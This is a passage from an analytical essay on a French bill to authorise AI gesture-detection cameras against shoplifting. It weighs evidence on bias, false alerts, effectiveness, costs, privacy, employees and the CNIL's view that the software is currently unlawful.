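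In Veesion's case this could happen through the ratings that shop staff give to alerts. A guard might see two equally ambiguous clips and mark the one with a young Black man as a theft and the one with an elderly white woman as a mistake. If those ratings are used for training, the network could learn from the guard's prejudice, provided that something in the footage, such as clothing or a way of moving, distinguishes the two customers. The strength of this effect is unknown. Veesion could limit it by training only on cases in which staff had confirmed what happened at the till.

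Coulomme also warned that an algorithm might mistake a Black person holding a forehead thermometer for an armed terrorist. This would be an error in recognising objects rather than gestures, so it does not show that gesture analysis is biased, but it is relevant to software that recognises products in people's hands. Coulomme added that somebody whose only fault was their skin colour had already been arrested, but gave no name, place or date and did not link the case to a shop.

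Discrimination can also occur after the software raises an alert. Staff see the customer's face in the clip, so they can ignore an alert about a regular customer and follow a stranger who made the same movement. Unbiased software would not prevent this, and the alert might make a biased decision look objective.

No published figures compare alerts, or staff responses to them, across different groups of customers. Collecting such figures from real shoppers would be difficult because the GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin. Researchers could test the software, though not the guards, by having actors of different ages and skin colours make the same movements in front of the same cameras. Until somebody runs such a test, Midy's statement that the system is less biased than humans is a reasonable hypothesis.

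### People who shop differently

Some customers may attract false alerts because of how they pick up or carry goods. Shoppers who use a rucksack as a basket put goods into a bag, as thieves do. Parents with no free hand may put groceries under a pushchair or hang them from its handle. A wheelchair user may hold products in their lap, close to the body, where the software checks for concealment. Someone with a tremor, a prosthetic arm or the use of only one hand may reach for a shelf in a way that was rare in the training footage.

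These are predictions based on how the software works. There is no known test of Veesion's product on such shoppers, and a good training set could include many of them. Years of supermarket footage should contain plenty of parents with pushchairs, for example. The problem is likely to be worse for people with unusual disabilities, because a system learns least about movements that are rare in its training footage.

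An average error rate would hide how unevenly false alerts can fall on shoppers. If a parent shops twice a week and each visit carries a 0.5% chance of a false alert, they will trigger about one every two years and probably never know. If their pushchair raises the chance to 10%, they will trigger about ten a year in the same shop, with the same staff looking at the clips, and the guards may well come to recognise them. Turning off the alert for bags would spare some of these customers, but it would also spare thieves who use bags.

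### What staff may do after an alert

An alert gives staff no extra legal powers. They may watch the customer, walk over and offer help, or ask whether the customer has forgotten to pay for something. The customer may decline to answer.

Detaining somebody is more serious. Under Article 73 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure, anyone may apprehend a person caught committing an offence that carries a prison sentence, such as theft, but must then hand them over to the police. A guard who has watched a customer hide a bottle and pass the till without paying is in a much stronger position than one who has only seen the clip.

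Under Article L. 613-2 of the Internal Security Code, private security guards checking an alert can visually inspect a customer's bag, but they need the customer's consent to search it, however high the system's score. If the customer refuses, the guards can call the police.

Most alerts seem to have much milder consequences. Midy told the committee that a shopkeeper who sees a suspicious gesture usually just makes sure the customer goes through the till, and rarely takes matters further because nobody wants a scene in the shop. Paul Molac, a centrist deputy who opposed the bill, said that shopkeepers treat theft in general similarly, mostly recovering the goods and reporting only repeat offenders.

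If that is right, an innocent shopper who triggers an alert usually gets a few minutes of attention from staff. Some people would not notice, while others would find it humiliating, especially if it kept happening. The danger is greater when a shopkeeper is inexperienced, angry about earlier thefts or too confident in the software. On 2 February, Élisa Martin of La France insoumise asked the full chamber to imagine the trouble with customers that a false alert could cause (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2026). Coulomme had argued in committee that the technology would also put shopkeepers at more risk, because they would be the ones who had to stop suspects.

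No documented case has come to light of a French shop wrongly accusing a customer because of a gesture alert. This is mildly reassuring after several years of use in thousands of shops, since the press would probably have reported a violent or prolonged wrongful detention. It is much weaker evidence that minor embarrassments are rare, because a customer whom a guard follows to the till or asks to open a bag usually has no way of knowing that software prompted it, and the shop has little reason to tell anyone.

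## Does the software reduce theft, and does it pay for itself?

Shopkeepers might put up with false alerts if the software saved them enough money. The CNIL was not convinced that Veesion had shown such savings. Most figures in the public debate, including those for the scale of theft, are round numbers without a clear origin.

### How much do French shops lose?

Deputies from several parties said that the Interior Ministry had recorded about 42,000 shop thefts in a year, but they disagreed about which year. In the committee debate that Midy (2026) reproduces in *Sur la proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants*, Katiana Levavasseur of the National Rally and Agnès Firmin Le Bodo of the centre-right Horizons group said 2022, while Brigitte Liso, from Midy's own party, said 2024. In the full chamber on 2 February, according to the verbatim record of the Assemblée nationale,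 Firmin Le Bodo again said 2022, with a rise of 14% on the year before, and Rancoule said 2024, with a rise of 25%.

Both can be right only if recorded thefts fell by a fifth in 2023, to about 34,000, and nobody in the debate mentioned such a fall. The earlier date is more likely. Marie-Pierre Vedrenne, the junior interior minister, called out "Tout à fait!" (quite so) when Firmin Le Bodo gave it, and Levavasseur said that earlier parliamentary work had already cited the figure. Some deputies may have put a newer date on an old number. None of them cited the ministry's yearly series, which would settle the question.

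Complaints about shoplifting rose by 9% between 2024 and 2025 and continued to rise in the first half of 2026, according to ministry figures in RTL's *Des fois, ils ne nous laissent que le carton* (2026).

Complaints are a poor measure of theft, though. Midy and Molac agree that shopkeepers rarely file them. Élisabeth de Maistre, a conservative deputy who supported the bill, said that only a tenth of complaints lead to a conviction and that this discourages victims from reporting thefts. With about 300,000 shops in France, 42,000 thefts a year would mean one theft per shop every seven years, which can't be close to the real number.

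Shopkeepers' own answers suggest that theft is far more common. Several deputies said that 82% of shopkeepers had reported being victims of theft in 2024, and de Maistre added that more than half had noticed a clear increase. Levavasseur attributed what seems to be the same survey to an association she did not name. Nobody gave the sample size or explained how the association had chosen its respondents, and shopkeepers who are fed up with theft are probably more likely to answer. According to Levavasseur, a single theft in the year was enough for a shopkeeper to count as a victim, so the survey can't show how much theft costs.

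De Maistre put the cost at nearly €7 billion a year in committee and nearly €7.3 billion in the chamber five days later. She named no source either time, so it is hard to know what the figure includes. Staff usually record the expired or broken goods they throw out, but other losses are discovered only when somebody counts the stock and compares it with the sales records. Retailers call this second kind unexplained loss, and theft is only part of it.

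Calderón (2026), in *Los hurtos concentran el 81% de las pérdidas del comercio*, puts unexplained loss in Spanish shops at €2,932 million for 2025, with 81% due to theft and the rest to administrative errors and fraud by suppliers. If de Maistre's €7 billion is really a total for unexplained loss, and France resembles Spain, theft would account for about €5.7 billion. That figure may include theft by staff, since the Spanish breakdown has no separate category for it.

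Gesture-detection software can reduce only the losses that customers cause in front of a camera. It won't correct an error in a delivery note or catch an employee taking goods from the stockroom. Latombe pointed out that cameras can't go in fitting rooms, which he called the main source of trouble in some shops.

### What the users say

Two users gave Farrant figures for their savings. Arul Judson, who runs a supermarket, lost nearly €60,000 in his first year, before he had the software, and says his losses have since fallen by roughly half. Gharbi, the Paris pharmacist, pays €200 a month for the software and estimates that it saves €4,000 a year plus the cost of a security guard.

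Gharbi's estimate of €4,000 a year is plausible, since it comes to about €330 a month, or eleven face creams at €30 each. It is unclear whether the estimate already deducts the subscription, which costs €2,400 a year. If it doesn't, the gain is €1,600 before counting staff time. A full-time guard would cost many times €4,000, but avoiding that cost is a saving only if the pharmacy would otherwise have hired one.

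Judson's claim implies a saving of about €30,000 a year. Veesion's figures for 2022 work out at about 600 alerts a year for the average shop, so each alert, including the false ones, would have to save him an average of €50. A supermarket probably gets more alerts than the average shop, and some thieves may stay away once they know about the software, so the claim could be true. But a saving that large seems to require a good deal of deterrence or a lot of expensive goods.

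Midy also told the chamber that Samuel Gohier, who manages an organic shop in Quiberon, had cut thefts by 90% in a few weeks, and that Alesio Ferroni, at one in Mirepoix, had cut them to a third of their previous level. Midy later said that both cases came from circuits-bio.com, a news site for the organic trade. Martin dismissed the examples in reply.

It is hard to see how Gohier could have measured a 90% fall so quickly. A full stock count takes a lot of work, and few small shops do one every few weeks. He may have relied on the thefts that staff noticed, but if the software works, staff should notice more thefts at first, even while the total is falling. Quiberon is also a seaside resort, where customer numbers can change a lot in a few weeks.

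### Where the 20% to 50% comes from

Midy mainly claimed that the software reduces theft by 20% to 50%. He told the committee that the 2,000 or 3,000 shopkeepers who had installed it had seen a fall of this size. Chatelain asked how the sample had been chosen and whether Veesion had supplied the numbers. Midy said they came from several of the companies he had consulted, the trade body Perifem and "available scientific data", and promised to look for details of the method.

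Chatelain asked again in the chamber, and Midy cited the same hearings along with real cases in the United Kingdom and the United States. This is hard to reconcile with his explanation in committee that he had left out foreign data because those countries often allow biometrics or facial recognition, so the measured effect there was much greater. De Maistre gave her own range, 30% to 50%, and said that similar tools in Germany and the Netherlands had reduced theft by 30% in the areas that used them. She gave no source for these figures either.

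The companies may be right. They have data from far more shops than anybody else, but they also have an incentive to quote their most satisfied customers. Midy gave the Assembly no evidence it could check. He said that the software's effectiveness was very clear and that the experiment would make it possible to document it. Hadrien Clouet, a deputy from La France insoumise, interjected that in that case it was not so clear.

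Midy's better argument in committee was that British and American shopkeepers keep paying their subscriptions, and don't do so to please the vendors. The Carrefour Market in Bordeaux had kept the software for four years. Owners have their own money at stake and see their own stock counts, so renewals are some evidence that the software helps, but weaker evidence of how much. An owner may well pay a modest subscription for peace of mind, and those who found the software useless will have cancelled and no longer appear in the vendor's figures.

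Julien Brugerolles, a left-wing deputy, said that no public or scientific documentation showed that the technology was effective. Nobody in the debate cited a controlled study in response, comparing shops that use the software with similar shops that don't. The closest thing to independent evidence was about street cameras. Martin quoted a 2020 report in which the Court of Auditors found no overall correlation between public cameras and either the level of street crime or the share of crimes solved. She also cited a 2021 study, carried out around Grenoble for the gendarmerie's research centre, that found little preventive effect.

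These findings don't transfer well to shops, because a shop assistant who gets an alert may be twenty metres from the thief, while a police patrol may be on the other side of town. A simple correlation could also hide a real benefit, since towns with more crime may install more cameras. If anything, the findings support Midy's complaint that cameras are of little use when nobody is watching them.

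### Why losses can fall without the software

A shopkeeper who compares losses before and after installing the software can't tell what would have happened without it. SecurityInfoWatch's *NRF Study* (2026), about a survey by the American retail federation, reports that shoplifting in the United States declined in 2025. An American shop that installed the software at the start of that year could have seen its losses fall even if the software did nothing. In France, complaints rose by 9% in 2025, so the same comparison may understate the software's effect. A shop whose losses stayed level may have done better than its neighbours.

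Shopkeepers are also most likely to buy the software after a bad year. Suppose a supermarket's losses vary a lot but average €40,000 a year, and the owner signs up after losing €60,000. The next year's losses would most likely fall by a third, to about €40,000, even without the software, but the owner might credit it with the whole drop. Judson's starting point was his first year in business, when a new owner is still learning which shelves thieves target and which customers to watch, so some of the improvement would probably have come anyway. An owner worried enough to buy software may also move the spirits closer to the till or talk to the staff about theft.

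Theft can also move elsewhere. Hervé Saulignac, a Socialist deputy, argued in committee that a notice about AI cameras would send thieves to a shop without them. The shopkeeper who pays for the software would still save money, but this matters to Parliament because the country gains nothing if the losses move to another shop. Martin said that 80% of shop theft is opportunistic. If that is right, Saulignac's worry may be exaggerated, since someone who steals on impulse is unlikely to go to another shop to do it. Organised thieves are more likely to move, and they may also change their methods. The American survey found that organised retail crime and fraud had increased while shoplifting declined.

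### The sums for one shop

Midy bases the economic case on theft costing a shop up to 4% of its sales, when the average profit margin is 2%. At those rates, a shop with €1 million in annual sales would lose €40,000 to theft and make €20,000 in profit. Cutting theft by 20% to 50% would save it €8,000 to €20,000 a year before costs, enough at the upper end to double its profit.

However, 4% is the maximum, and the typical rate must be much lower. If theft took 4% of sales everywhere, a national loss of €7 billion would mean French shops sell only €175 billion of goods a year in total. That is less than €600,000 per shop, including hypermarkets, and the true average is almost certainly much higher. If theft is 1% of sales, a shop with €1 million in sales loses €10,000, and the same percentage reduction in theft saves it between €2,000 and €5,000.

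Even these amounts may be too high. If a would-be thief puts a €10 bottle back, the shop saves the cost of replacing it, perhaps €7 or €8. It gains the full €10 only if the person pays for the bottle and would not otherwise have bought it.

Latombe said that the technology cost a fortune, while Midy told the committee that existing offers were around €20 a month, a tenth of what Gharbi pays. The two prices could be for different products. They would also be consistent if €20 were the price per camera and the pharmacy had ten cameras, but this isn't stated in either source.

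€20 a month is unlikely to be Veesion's usual price for a whole shop. At that price, the 3,900 clients it had in 2024 would have brought in less than €1 million a year, or about €9,400 for each of its 100 employees. Gharbi's price is much more plausible for a company of that size, although investors can cover losses for a while. Martin suggested that vendors might also charge low prices because they want footage to train their software.

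Checking alerts also adds staff costs. If it takes three minutes to watch a clip, find the customer and see whether they pay, 50 alerts a month take up 30 hours a year. At €20 an hour, that adds €600 a year. Ten alerts a day, over 26 working days a month, would add about €3,100 a year, and much of this could be spent on false alerts.

The software pays for itself once it cuts theft by the fraction C / (S × t), where S is the shop's yearly sales, t is the share of sales lost to theft, and C is the yearly cost of the software and staff time. The table shows this break-even point for a shop with €1 million in sales, with stolen goods valued at their selling price.

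| Theft as a share of sales | €20 a month, 50 alerts a month | €200 a month, 50 alerts a month | €200 a month, 10 alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 7.5% | 14% |
| 1% | 8% | 30% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 17% | 60% | Never pays |

A shop that loses 4% of its sales to theft should probably buy the software even if Midy's range is far too optimistic. At 1% and Gharbi's price, the software has to cut theft by 30% to break even, which is inside the range, but an owner would want better evidence before counting on it. A small shop with €300,000 in sales and theft at 1% loses €3,000 a year, the same as the cost in the middle column, so the software would have to eliminate theft entirely to break even. At €20 a month, it would need to cut theft by 28%. Whether the bill would help small shopkeepers therefore depends heavily on the price. These sums apply only to shops that already have cameras. Molac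 doubted that a rural shopkeeper in his constituency could afford both cameras and the software.

### Mirrors, blind spots and locked cabinets

Opponents of the bill said that simpler measures work just as well. Martin listed several in committee and repeated them in the chamber:

| Measure | Claimed effect |
|---|---|
| Removing blind spots, Toulouse | 22% less theft in three months |
| Curved mirrors, Lyon | 38% less theft |
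| Securing the places where most theft happens | 55% lower losses |
| "Alert systems" | 23% less theft |

She attributed the 55% figure to a study by the consumer association UFC-Que Choisir. She did not say who ran the Toulouse and Lyon tests, in how many shops, or in what year. She also did not explain what the "alert systems" were, and the term could even cover software like Veesion's.

These figures deserve as much caution as Midy's. Three months is a short time to measure theft, and a shop that puts up mirrors after a bad winter can expect less theft in spring even without them. The 55% is also ambiguous. If it applies only to the secured shelves, and those shelves account for half of the shop's losses, total losses fall by about 27%. These figures don't establish that mirrors work better than software, or that locking up the whisky works better than both.

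Martin's alternatives have the advantage of being simple. A shop buys a mirror once, and the mirror produces no clips of customers and no alerts for staff to check. Midy accepted that mirrors were useful but objected that the shopkeeper has to keep looking at them. He called the software a "mirror 2.0" that does this automatically. His objection is fair for a busy cashier, although a mirror may also deter a thief who can't tell whether anyone is looking.

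Locked cabinets protect expensive goods well, but customers have to find someone with a key, and some will give up. Latombe also recommended radio-frequency tags, which are much more practical for a jacket than for a piece of cheese. A shop would probably do best to start with its layout, since moving a shelf costs little and gives the cameras a better view, which would help if the owner later buys the software.

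### A trial that would give an answer

A proper trial would take shops that want the software and already have cameras, then choose at random which get it first and which wait a year. The two groups should start out with similar owners, customers and histories of bad years, and a national rise or fall in theft would affect both. Self-selection would not bias the comparison, because the owners in both groups wanted the software.

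The comparison should use unexplained loss as a share of sales rather than alerts or arrests, because shops without the software have no alerts to count. Each shop would need a full stock count at the start and end of the year, and more frequent counts of a few dozen often stolen products, such as spirits, razor blades and cosmetics. Ideally the people counting would not know which shops had the software. Jordan Guitton, a National Rally deputy, told the committee that no report could precisely measure the deterrent effect of cameras. Stock counts would include that effect, because goods that nobody tried to steal would not be missing.

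The number of shops a trial needs depends on how much the yearly change in losses varies from shop to shop. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, each group needs about 15.7 × (s/d)² shops, where s is the standard deviation of that change and d is the size of the cut the trial should be able to detect. If s is 40%, which is only a guess, each group needs 63 shops to detect a 20% cut and about 250 to detect a 10% cut. With that much variation, some shops will halve their losses by luck, so a single shop that does so is very weak evidence.

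A third group could get mirrors, better sightlines and locked cabinets for the most-stolen goods, at the same cost as the software. This would test Martin's claim and Midy's in the same year. To find out whether theft moves to other shops, researchers could randomise whole shopping streets instead of single shops and count stock in nearby shops without the software, though this would require more shops. All the shops should record how much time staff spend on alerts. The analysis should include shops that stop using the software halfway through, since leaving them out would bring back the bias towards satisfied customers.

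If the CNIL is right, such a trial would first need a law in France. The evaluation that the bill provides for would be far more informative if prefects authorised shops in random order. Veesion also sells abroad, where it could run a trial without waiting for Parliament. Chains rarely install new software in all their shops in the same week, so a foreign retailer with 130 shops to equip could choose the order at random and get a usable answer for little more than the cost of the extra stock counts.

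## Why do critics object when the cameras were already there?

Many critics would oppose the software even if a trial showed that it halved theft. Some of them do not object to ordinary shop cameras. Chatelain told the full chamber on 2 February that a shopkeeper's right to install cameras was not in dispute, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du lundi 2 février 2026* (2026). She objected to AI analysing what the cameras film.

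### Analysing everyone to find a few

If ten of every 1,000 visitors to a shop steal, the software also analyses the movements of the 990 who don't. Chatelain described this as surveillance of people's most everyday activities, such as buying food or going to the hairdresser. In *Amendement N° 2*, Martin, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026) proposed banning all automatic analysis of security footage, arguing that such software looks for behaviour that is harmless in itself, like sitting, standing or running. The Assembly rejected the amendment by 83 votes to 31.

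One reply to these critics is that a guard watches everyone too. A guard may also follow a customer around, which most people would find more unpleasant than a program they never notice. With the software, staff receive clips only of the few customers who trigger an alert, so most customers get no human attention.

The cameras were already there, but Midy's own case for the software is that hardly anybody watches them. Cashiers have been too busy to look, so customers have had a good deal of privacy in practice. Whether they lose it depends on whether being analysed by a machine counts as being watched if no person ever sees the result. Measuring accuracy or theft will not settle that question. Midy thinks the software is a long way from Big Brother. Martin told the chamber that the real danger in Orwell's *1984* was a power that could make people give up their privacy.

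Midy also told the committee that the software keeps no images, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the debate. He said it analyses the live video on the shop's own system and sends an alert lasting a few seconds. The ordinary camera system still keeps its recordings for up to 30 days. Saulignac asked how a manager who heard about an offence could resist going back through them. Martin proposed cutting the period to 48 hours, which Midy said was far too short for the courts. Rancoule, who worked in private security for eight years, added that investigators often asked shops for footage in cases of domestic violence or money laundering.

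Midy's description does not fit every product in use. The Bordeaux supermarket's alerts were video clips sent through Telegram, and these stay stored on a phone unless they are deleted. His statement makes more sense as a description of what the bill would require. Alerts also make the ordinary recordings more useful, because staff know which few seconds of a month's footage to look for.

The safeguard Midy stressed most was that a person always decides what to do. This is useful because it prevents the system from locking the door or banning a customer by itself. But it does little to answer the objection about mass analysis, because the software has already analysed everybody by the time a person decides anything.

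### Is staying away a real choice?

Midy told the chamber that nobody can avoid the street, but that a customer who doesn't want AI cameras can go to another shop. He used this difference to explain why preventing theft could justify the software in shops, when the Olympic experiment had needed the threat of terrorism to justify it.

In Paris, this is a fairly good argument at present, since few shops use the software and there is usually another supermarket nearby. It is a poor argument in a small town with one pharmacy, because people can't easily put off buying medicine. It would also weaken if the bill worked as Midy hopes, since each shop that installed the software would leave customers with one fewer alternative. Some customers might order online instead, which would hurt the small shops he wants to protect.

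Customers can't avoid the software unless they know about it. Farrant wrote that French law does not require shops to tell customers when they use it. Martin pointed out in committee that the data protection law of 1978 already requires clear information for the public, though there may be no rule specific to this software. Some shops do put up notices. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net linked to pictures of posters announcing the software and urged readers who saw one to tell the manager that the software was illegal.

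A notice can also be easy to miss. Saulignac said that some big supermarkets hide the notice about their ordinary cameras among the small ads. He proposed pictograms and audio messages, but Midy thought this too detailed for a law and preferred to require information before entry "by any appropriate means". Midy also accepted that customers could hardly exercise a right to object except by staying out of the shop, so their choice would depend almost entirely on the notice at the door. The usual camera symbol would not be enough, because it doesn't show that software is analysing their gestures.

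There is little evidence of what French shoppers think. Loan, a 65-year-old who spoke to Euronews, was not worried: "It's like a camera, after all. So it doesn't bother me." But Loan set conditions, including that the use was limited and that nobody shared the footage. Critics doubt that these conditions are being met, so Loan might answer differently after hearing about the clips on Telegram.

De Maistre told the committee that, according to a CNIL study, 68% of French people considered the lack of information about cameras and algorithms a major obstacle to accepting them. She gave no date, sample size or question wording, and the original study has not been found. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that 68% oppose the software, because some of them might accept it if shops were open about it. Others might object more strongly once they knew about it. A useful survey would describe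 a gesture alert, show people a sample clip, and ask separately about supermarkets and pharmacies.

### Does one permission lead to the next?

La Quadrature du Net accuses governments and companies of a "stratégie des petits pas" (strategy of small steps). Parliament renewed the Olympic experiment until 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Games, and has now extended police use to 2030. The group argues that each step makes the technology more familiar and prevents a proper debate about whether France wants it.

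The Comité d'évaluation had a similar concern. It called for very careful control of the technology, partly to prevent people from getting used to it as a means of surveillance. *Amendement N° 26* (Faucillon, K/Bidi et al., 2026), which sought to delete the bill's only article, quotes this warning.

The shop bill is good evidence for part of the argument, because permission to use the technology at the Olympics became a reason to allow it in shops. Midy copied many of the bill's safeguards from the Olympic law, and Levavasseur told the chamber that it would be paradoxical to accept the technology for a world event but refuse it to shopkeepers. The same evening, Rancoule tried to add assaults and medical emergencies to the bill. He said existing software could detect them, so this meant adding only "a little word" to the text. The Assembly rejected the addition by 75 votes to 21.

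Florent Boudié, who chairs the law committee, wanted to confine the experiment to international tourist zones and ten departments. Midy objected that he would not know how to tell shopkeepers in the Essonne, his own department, to stop using the software while those in neighbouring Seine-et-Marne carried on. The shops had installed it without permission, and Midy was using that fact to argue for a broader law.

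Ugo Bernalicis, of La France insoumise, told the law committee that general use had soon followed every such experiment. The Olympic precedent supports him so far, but Parliament can also narrow or stop a measure, as it has with the shop bill. The original bill was permanent and covered assaults as well as theft. The Assembly turned it into an experiment, brought the end date forward from 2031 to 2027, and restricted it to theft in shops and shopping centres. When Midy and colleagues tried to add the shop measure to the RIPOST security bill in July, the joint committee took it out.

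The theory of small steps also explains little about how the software reached the shops, because thousands installed it without waiting for permission. Sophie Ricourt Vaginay, a right-wing deputy, argued that opponents of the bill were letting the technology advance without a legal framework. Her argument is probably the best reply to La Quadrature du Net, though it assumes that shops that now ignore the CNIL would obey the limits in a new law.

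Latombe suggested checking whether they did by requiring the software to log every alert and every time somebody switched on an optional function. He said some municipal police forces had been unable to check how they had used facial recognition software because it kept no such log. An inspector could use the log to see whether a shop had gone beyond detecting gestures, rather than relying on the shopkeeper's or vendor's word.

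### What Britain shows

Many critics fear that shops will move from analysing gestures to recognising faces. Shops have a commercial reason to do so, since they would like to know when someone they caught stealing comes back. Sandra Regol, a Green deputy, told the chamber that some vendors advised customers to keep old footage to catch regular thieves on a later visit. Midy called out that this was forbidden by law.

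In Britain, large retailers already use facial recognition against shoplifting. Sainsbury's, the country's second-largest supermarket chain, began trials in 2025. By July 2026 it had the technology in just over 55 shops and planned to expand to as many as 200 by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026). Sainsbury's said that 90% of the people identified by the Facewatch system had not returned to its shops. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called the expansion "shameful" and urged shoppers to boycott the chain.

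The 90% figure doesn't show how much theft fell. Some of these people would not have come back anyway, and others may now steal from a different supermarket.

In Britain, a chain can move quickly from a trial to widespread use once its managers are satisfied. Human involvement does not always protect innocent customers. One shopper was mistakenly made to leave a store after a facial recognition alert. Such errors have led to apologies and promises of staff training, but these did not spare the shopper the embarrassment.

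When a gesture triggers an alert, staff can wait to see whether the customer pays, because the alert concerns something the customer has just done. A facial recognition alert concerns an earlier visit, so an innocent person can't clear it up by paying for today's shopping. A mistaken face match is therefore more likely than a false gesture alert to lead straight to a confrontation.

The comparison is weak evidence that France will follow the same path. Sainsbury's is not known to have started with gesture detection before moving to faces, and it did not need Parliament to approve a series of experiments. The law also differs, though less than Latombe suggested when he told the committee that Britain had no GDPR. Britain kept its own version after leaving the European Union, and shops there can use facial recognition if they meet its conditions. In France, the committee adopted *Amendement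 N° CL26* (Midy, 2026), which added to the bill a ban on facial recognition, any processing of biometric data and automatic links to other files of personal data. A later Parliament could remove this ban, but it would have to do so openly.

### The people who work there

A customer might spend an hour a week in a supermarket, while a full-time employee spends about 35. Employees also take products off shelves all day, carry them to the back and put them in boxes, so they may well trigger more alerts than customers do. Colleagues who know them can quickly dismiss these alerts. It isn't known whether Veesion's software can tell employees from customers or ignore them.

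The CNIL allows permanent filming of employees only in particular circumstances, such as a specific security need or the prevention of theft, according to *One in Five French Data Privacy Sanctions in 2025*, an article by L&E Global, an alliance of employment law firms. It does not consider filming employees while they work at the till justified, and it is especially strict about hidden cameras. Of the 83 sanctions it imposed in 2025, 16 concerned unlawful camera systems in workplaces, with fines from €5,000 to €100,000. These 16 cases are weak evidence of how many employers break the rules.

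Preventing theft can justify a camera above the spirits, but the same camera also films, for hours, the employee who restocks them. With ordinary cameras, a manager had to watch the video to check on that employee. Detection software could instead send alerts about the employee's movements to the manager's phone.

The bill would not clearly exclude this. *Amendement N° CL28* (Midy, 2026) limited the software to the sole purpose of preventing theft, which would rule out using it to time people's breaks. But employees steal too, and that purpose does not distinguish theft by staff from theft by customers. A rule that managers may use alerts for discipline only in cases of suspected theft would protect employees more clearly.

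French labour law already requires employers to tell staff about monitoring. Companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the elected staff committee before introducing it. A large supermarket would usually have to do this, but a pharmacy with six employees would not, so staff in the small shops Midy uses as examples have the least formal say.

No French union is known to have taken a public position on gesture-detection software. Their views would be useful because employees could benefit from the software as well as be harmed by it. Rancoule wanted it to detect assaults on staff and alert others if someone fell ill in a stockroom. Midy said that shopkeepers wanted this too, but that it was too complicated for the time available and that an on-screen alert does little to help someone who is being robbed. The narrower bill would therefore leave employees under the cameras without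 the safety functions that might have persuaded some of them to accept the software.

### Who benefits?

Critics say politicians are using small shopkeepers to promote a law for large chains. Éric Martineau, a centrist deputy, told the chamber that the cost would exclude bakers, independent booksellers and local craftspeople. He said that using them to justify the bill raised a problem of "political sincerity". Faucillon and colleagues also objected that the cost would exclude small businesses, although some, such as Gharbi's pharmacy, already pay for the software.

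Chatelain met grocers, florists and a hairdresser in Jarrie, near Grenoble, in January to discuss their safety. None of them mentioned AI cameras, and all praised the local gendarmes. This is weak evidence that small shops don't want the software, because the gendarmes were at the meeting and people rarely ask for a product they haven't heard of. Philippe Gosselin, a conservative deputy, met shopkeepers in Saint-Lô who were facing a series of thefts and break-ins, but gesture detection would not help them much with burglaries at night.

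Coulomme said that when he asked shopkeepers near his office why businesses were closing, they mentioned parking charges, franchise fees, rents and online competition, but not theft. They may well be right about closures in his town, but a shop can lose money to both theft and high rent. Yoann Gillet, a National Rally deputy and former shop manager, said that theft could bankrupt a business and that many small owners pay their employees before themselves. He also asked why Parliament shouldn't help larger shops too.

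Gillet's question is fair. If the software is acceptable in a bakery, it shouldn't be banned just because Carrefour would also benefit. But that benefit is a reason to judge the bill by its effects on all shops.

Vendors would certainly benefit from a law that encouraged more shops to subscribe, and the gain could be large. At Gharbi's price of €200 a month, 3,000 shops bring in about €7 million a year. If a tenth of France's 300,000 shops paid that price, or all of them paid the €20 a month that Midy mentioned, the companies would take in €72 million a year.

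Latombe went further and told the committee that Veesion had inspired the bill, or even written it. As evidence, he said sponsors had filed the same text, down to the comma, in both houses at the same hour on the same day. Chatelain also said the texts were identical, but that they had arrived a few days apart. The sponsors must have coordinated in either case, but that doesn't show who wrote the text, and a company may reasonably ask for a law that it says its customers need.

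### Theft, poverty and prices

Saulignac reminded the chamber that people in France were stealing to eat, and said that shopkeepers saw this themselves. He had told the committee that no camera had ever solved poverty. Coulomme claimed that the great majority of shoplifting met a vital need. He gave no figures, though such a broad claim requires them because people also steal spirits and cosmetics to sell.

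De Maistre answered that honest people pay for theft because shops pass the cost on to their customers. If theft amounts to 1% of sales and a shop passes on the whole cost, about €1 of a €100 basket covers it. Poor customers pay this too, and they spend a larger share of their income on food, which makes her argument stronger than a simple defence of shop owners.

The software would not necessarily make food noticeably cheaper. Cutting theft by 30% would save 30 cents on that basket before costs. For a shop with €1 million in sales, the software at Gharbi's price and the time spent on alerts would use up all of that saving. A shop that loses 4% of its sales to theft could save more, but it would lower its prices only if it had a competitive reason to.

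The software can't distinguish a hungry person hiding a cheese from someone who plans to sell it, but the shopkeeper might be able to. If staff only make sure the customer goes through the till, as Midy describes, a hungry person avoids a criminal record but still goes home without the food. The shopkeeper could point the person to a food bank or let them take the cheese. Parliament could fund more food aid whether or not it allowed the software, and that would do more for people who steal to eat than leaving the cameras unwatched.

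## Is the software legal in France, and why do shops still use it?

French shops that use gesture-detection software are very probably breaking the law. Midy, who sponsored the bill to legalise it, opened the committee debate reproduced in his report by saying that the practice was "not totally" authorised. He later conceded that shopkeepers had installed the software illegally. Euronews called this a legal grey area because no French law specifically authorises the technology, but the CNIL considers the software unlawful for that same reason.

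### How the CNIL reaches its conclusion

The CNIL set out its reasoning in July 2022 and has kept to it since. It starts from the internal security code, under which prefects authorise shop cameras. The code makes these cameras subject to the GDPR and the French data protection law of 1978, but it contains no rules on software that analyses the images. The CNIL accepts that this does not outlaw every kind of automatic analysis, but it holds that cameras covered by the code may not use such software until a specific law allows it and sets strict limits.

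The CNIL holds that analysis changes the nature of the camera. If that is right, a prefect's permission for the camera does not cover the software, though a shopkeeper might argue that whatever the code doesn't forbid is allowed.

The CNIL repeated this view in January 2026, in written answers to Midy's questions. Saulignac read parts of them to the committee, including passages that called algorithmic video surveillance "a new surveillance tool" and warned about massive processing of personal data. He said the answers sent a chill down his spine. Boudié, the committee's chair, pointed out that they were replies to a questionnaire, not a formal opinion on the bill, and that Midy's amendments were meant to address the CNIL's concerns.

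The second half of the argument is about the right to object. Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, and consent will not work here. As Nacera Bekhat of the CNIL told Baqué, "Walking through a store aisle does not mean I have consented to data processing." The obvious alternative is the shop's legitimate interest in preventing theft. In guidance for developers of AI systems, the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) gives three conditions for relying on this basis: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary, and it must not harm people's rights disproportionately.

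A shop that relies on legitimate interest must also respect Article 21 of the GDPR, which lets people object to the processing for reasons related to their own situation. If someone objects, the shop must stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. Thieves would have the most reason to object, and Bekhat said in October 2025 that anti-theft systems clearly could not work with an effective right to object.

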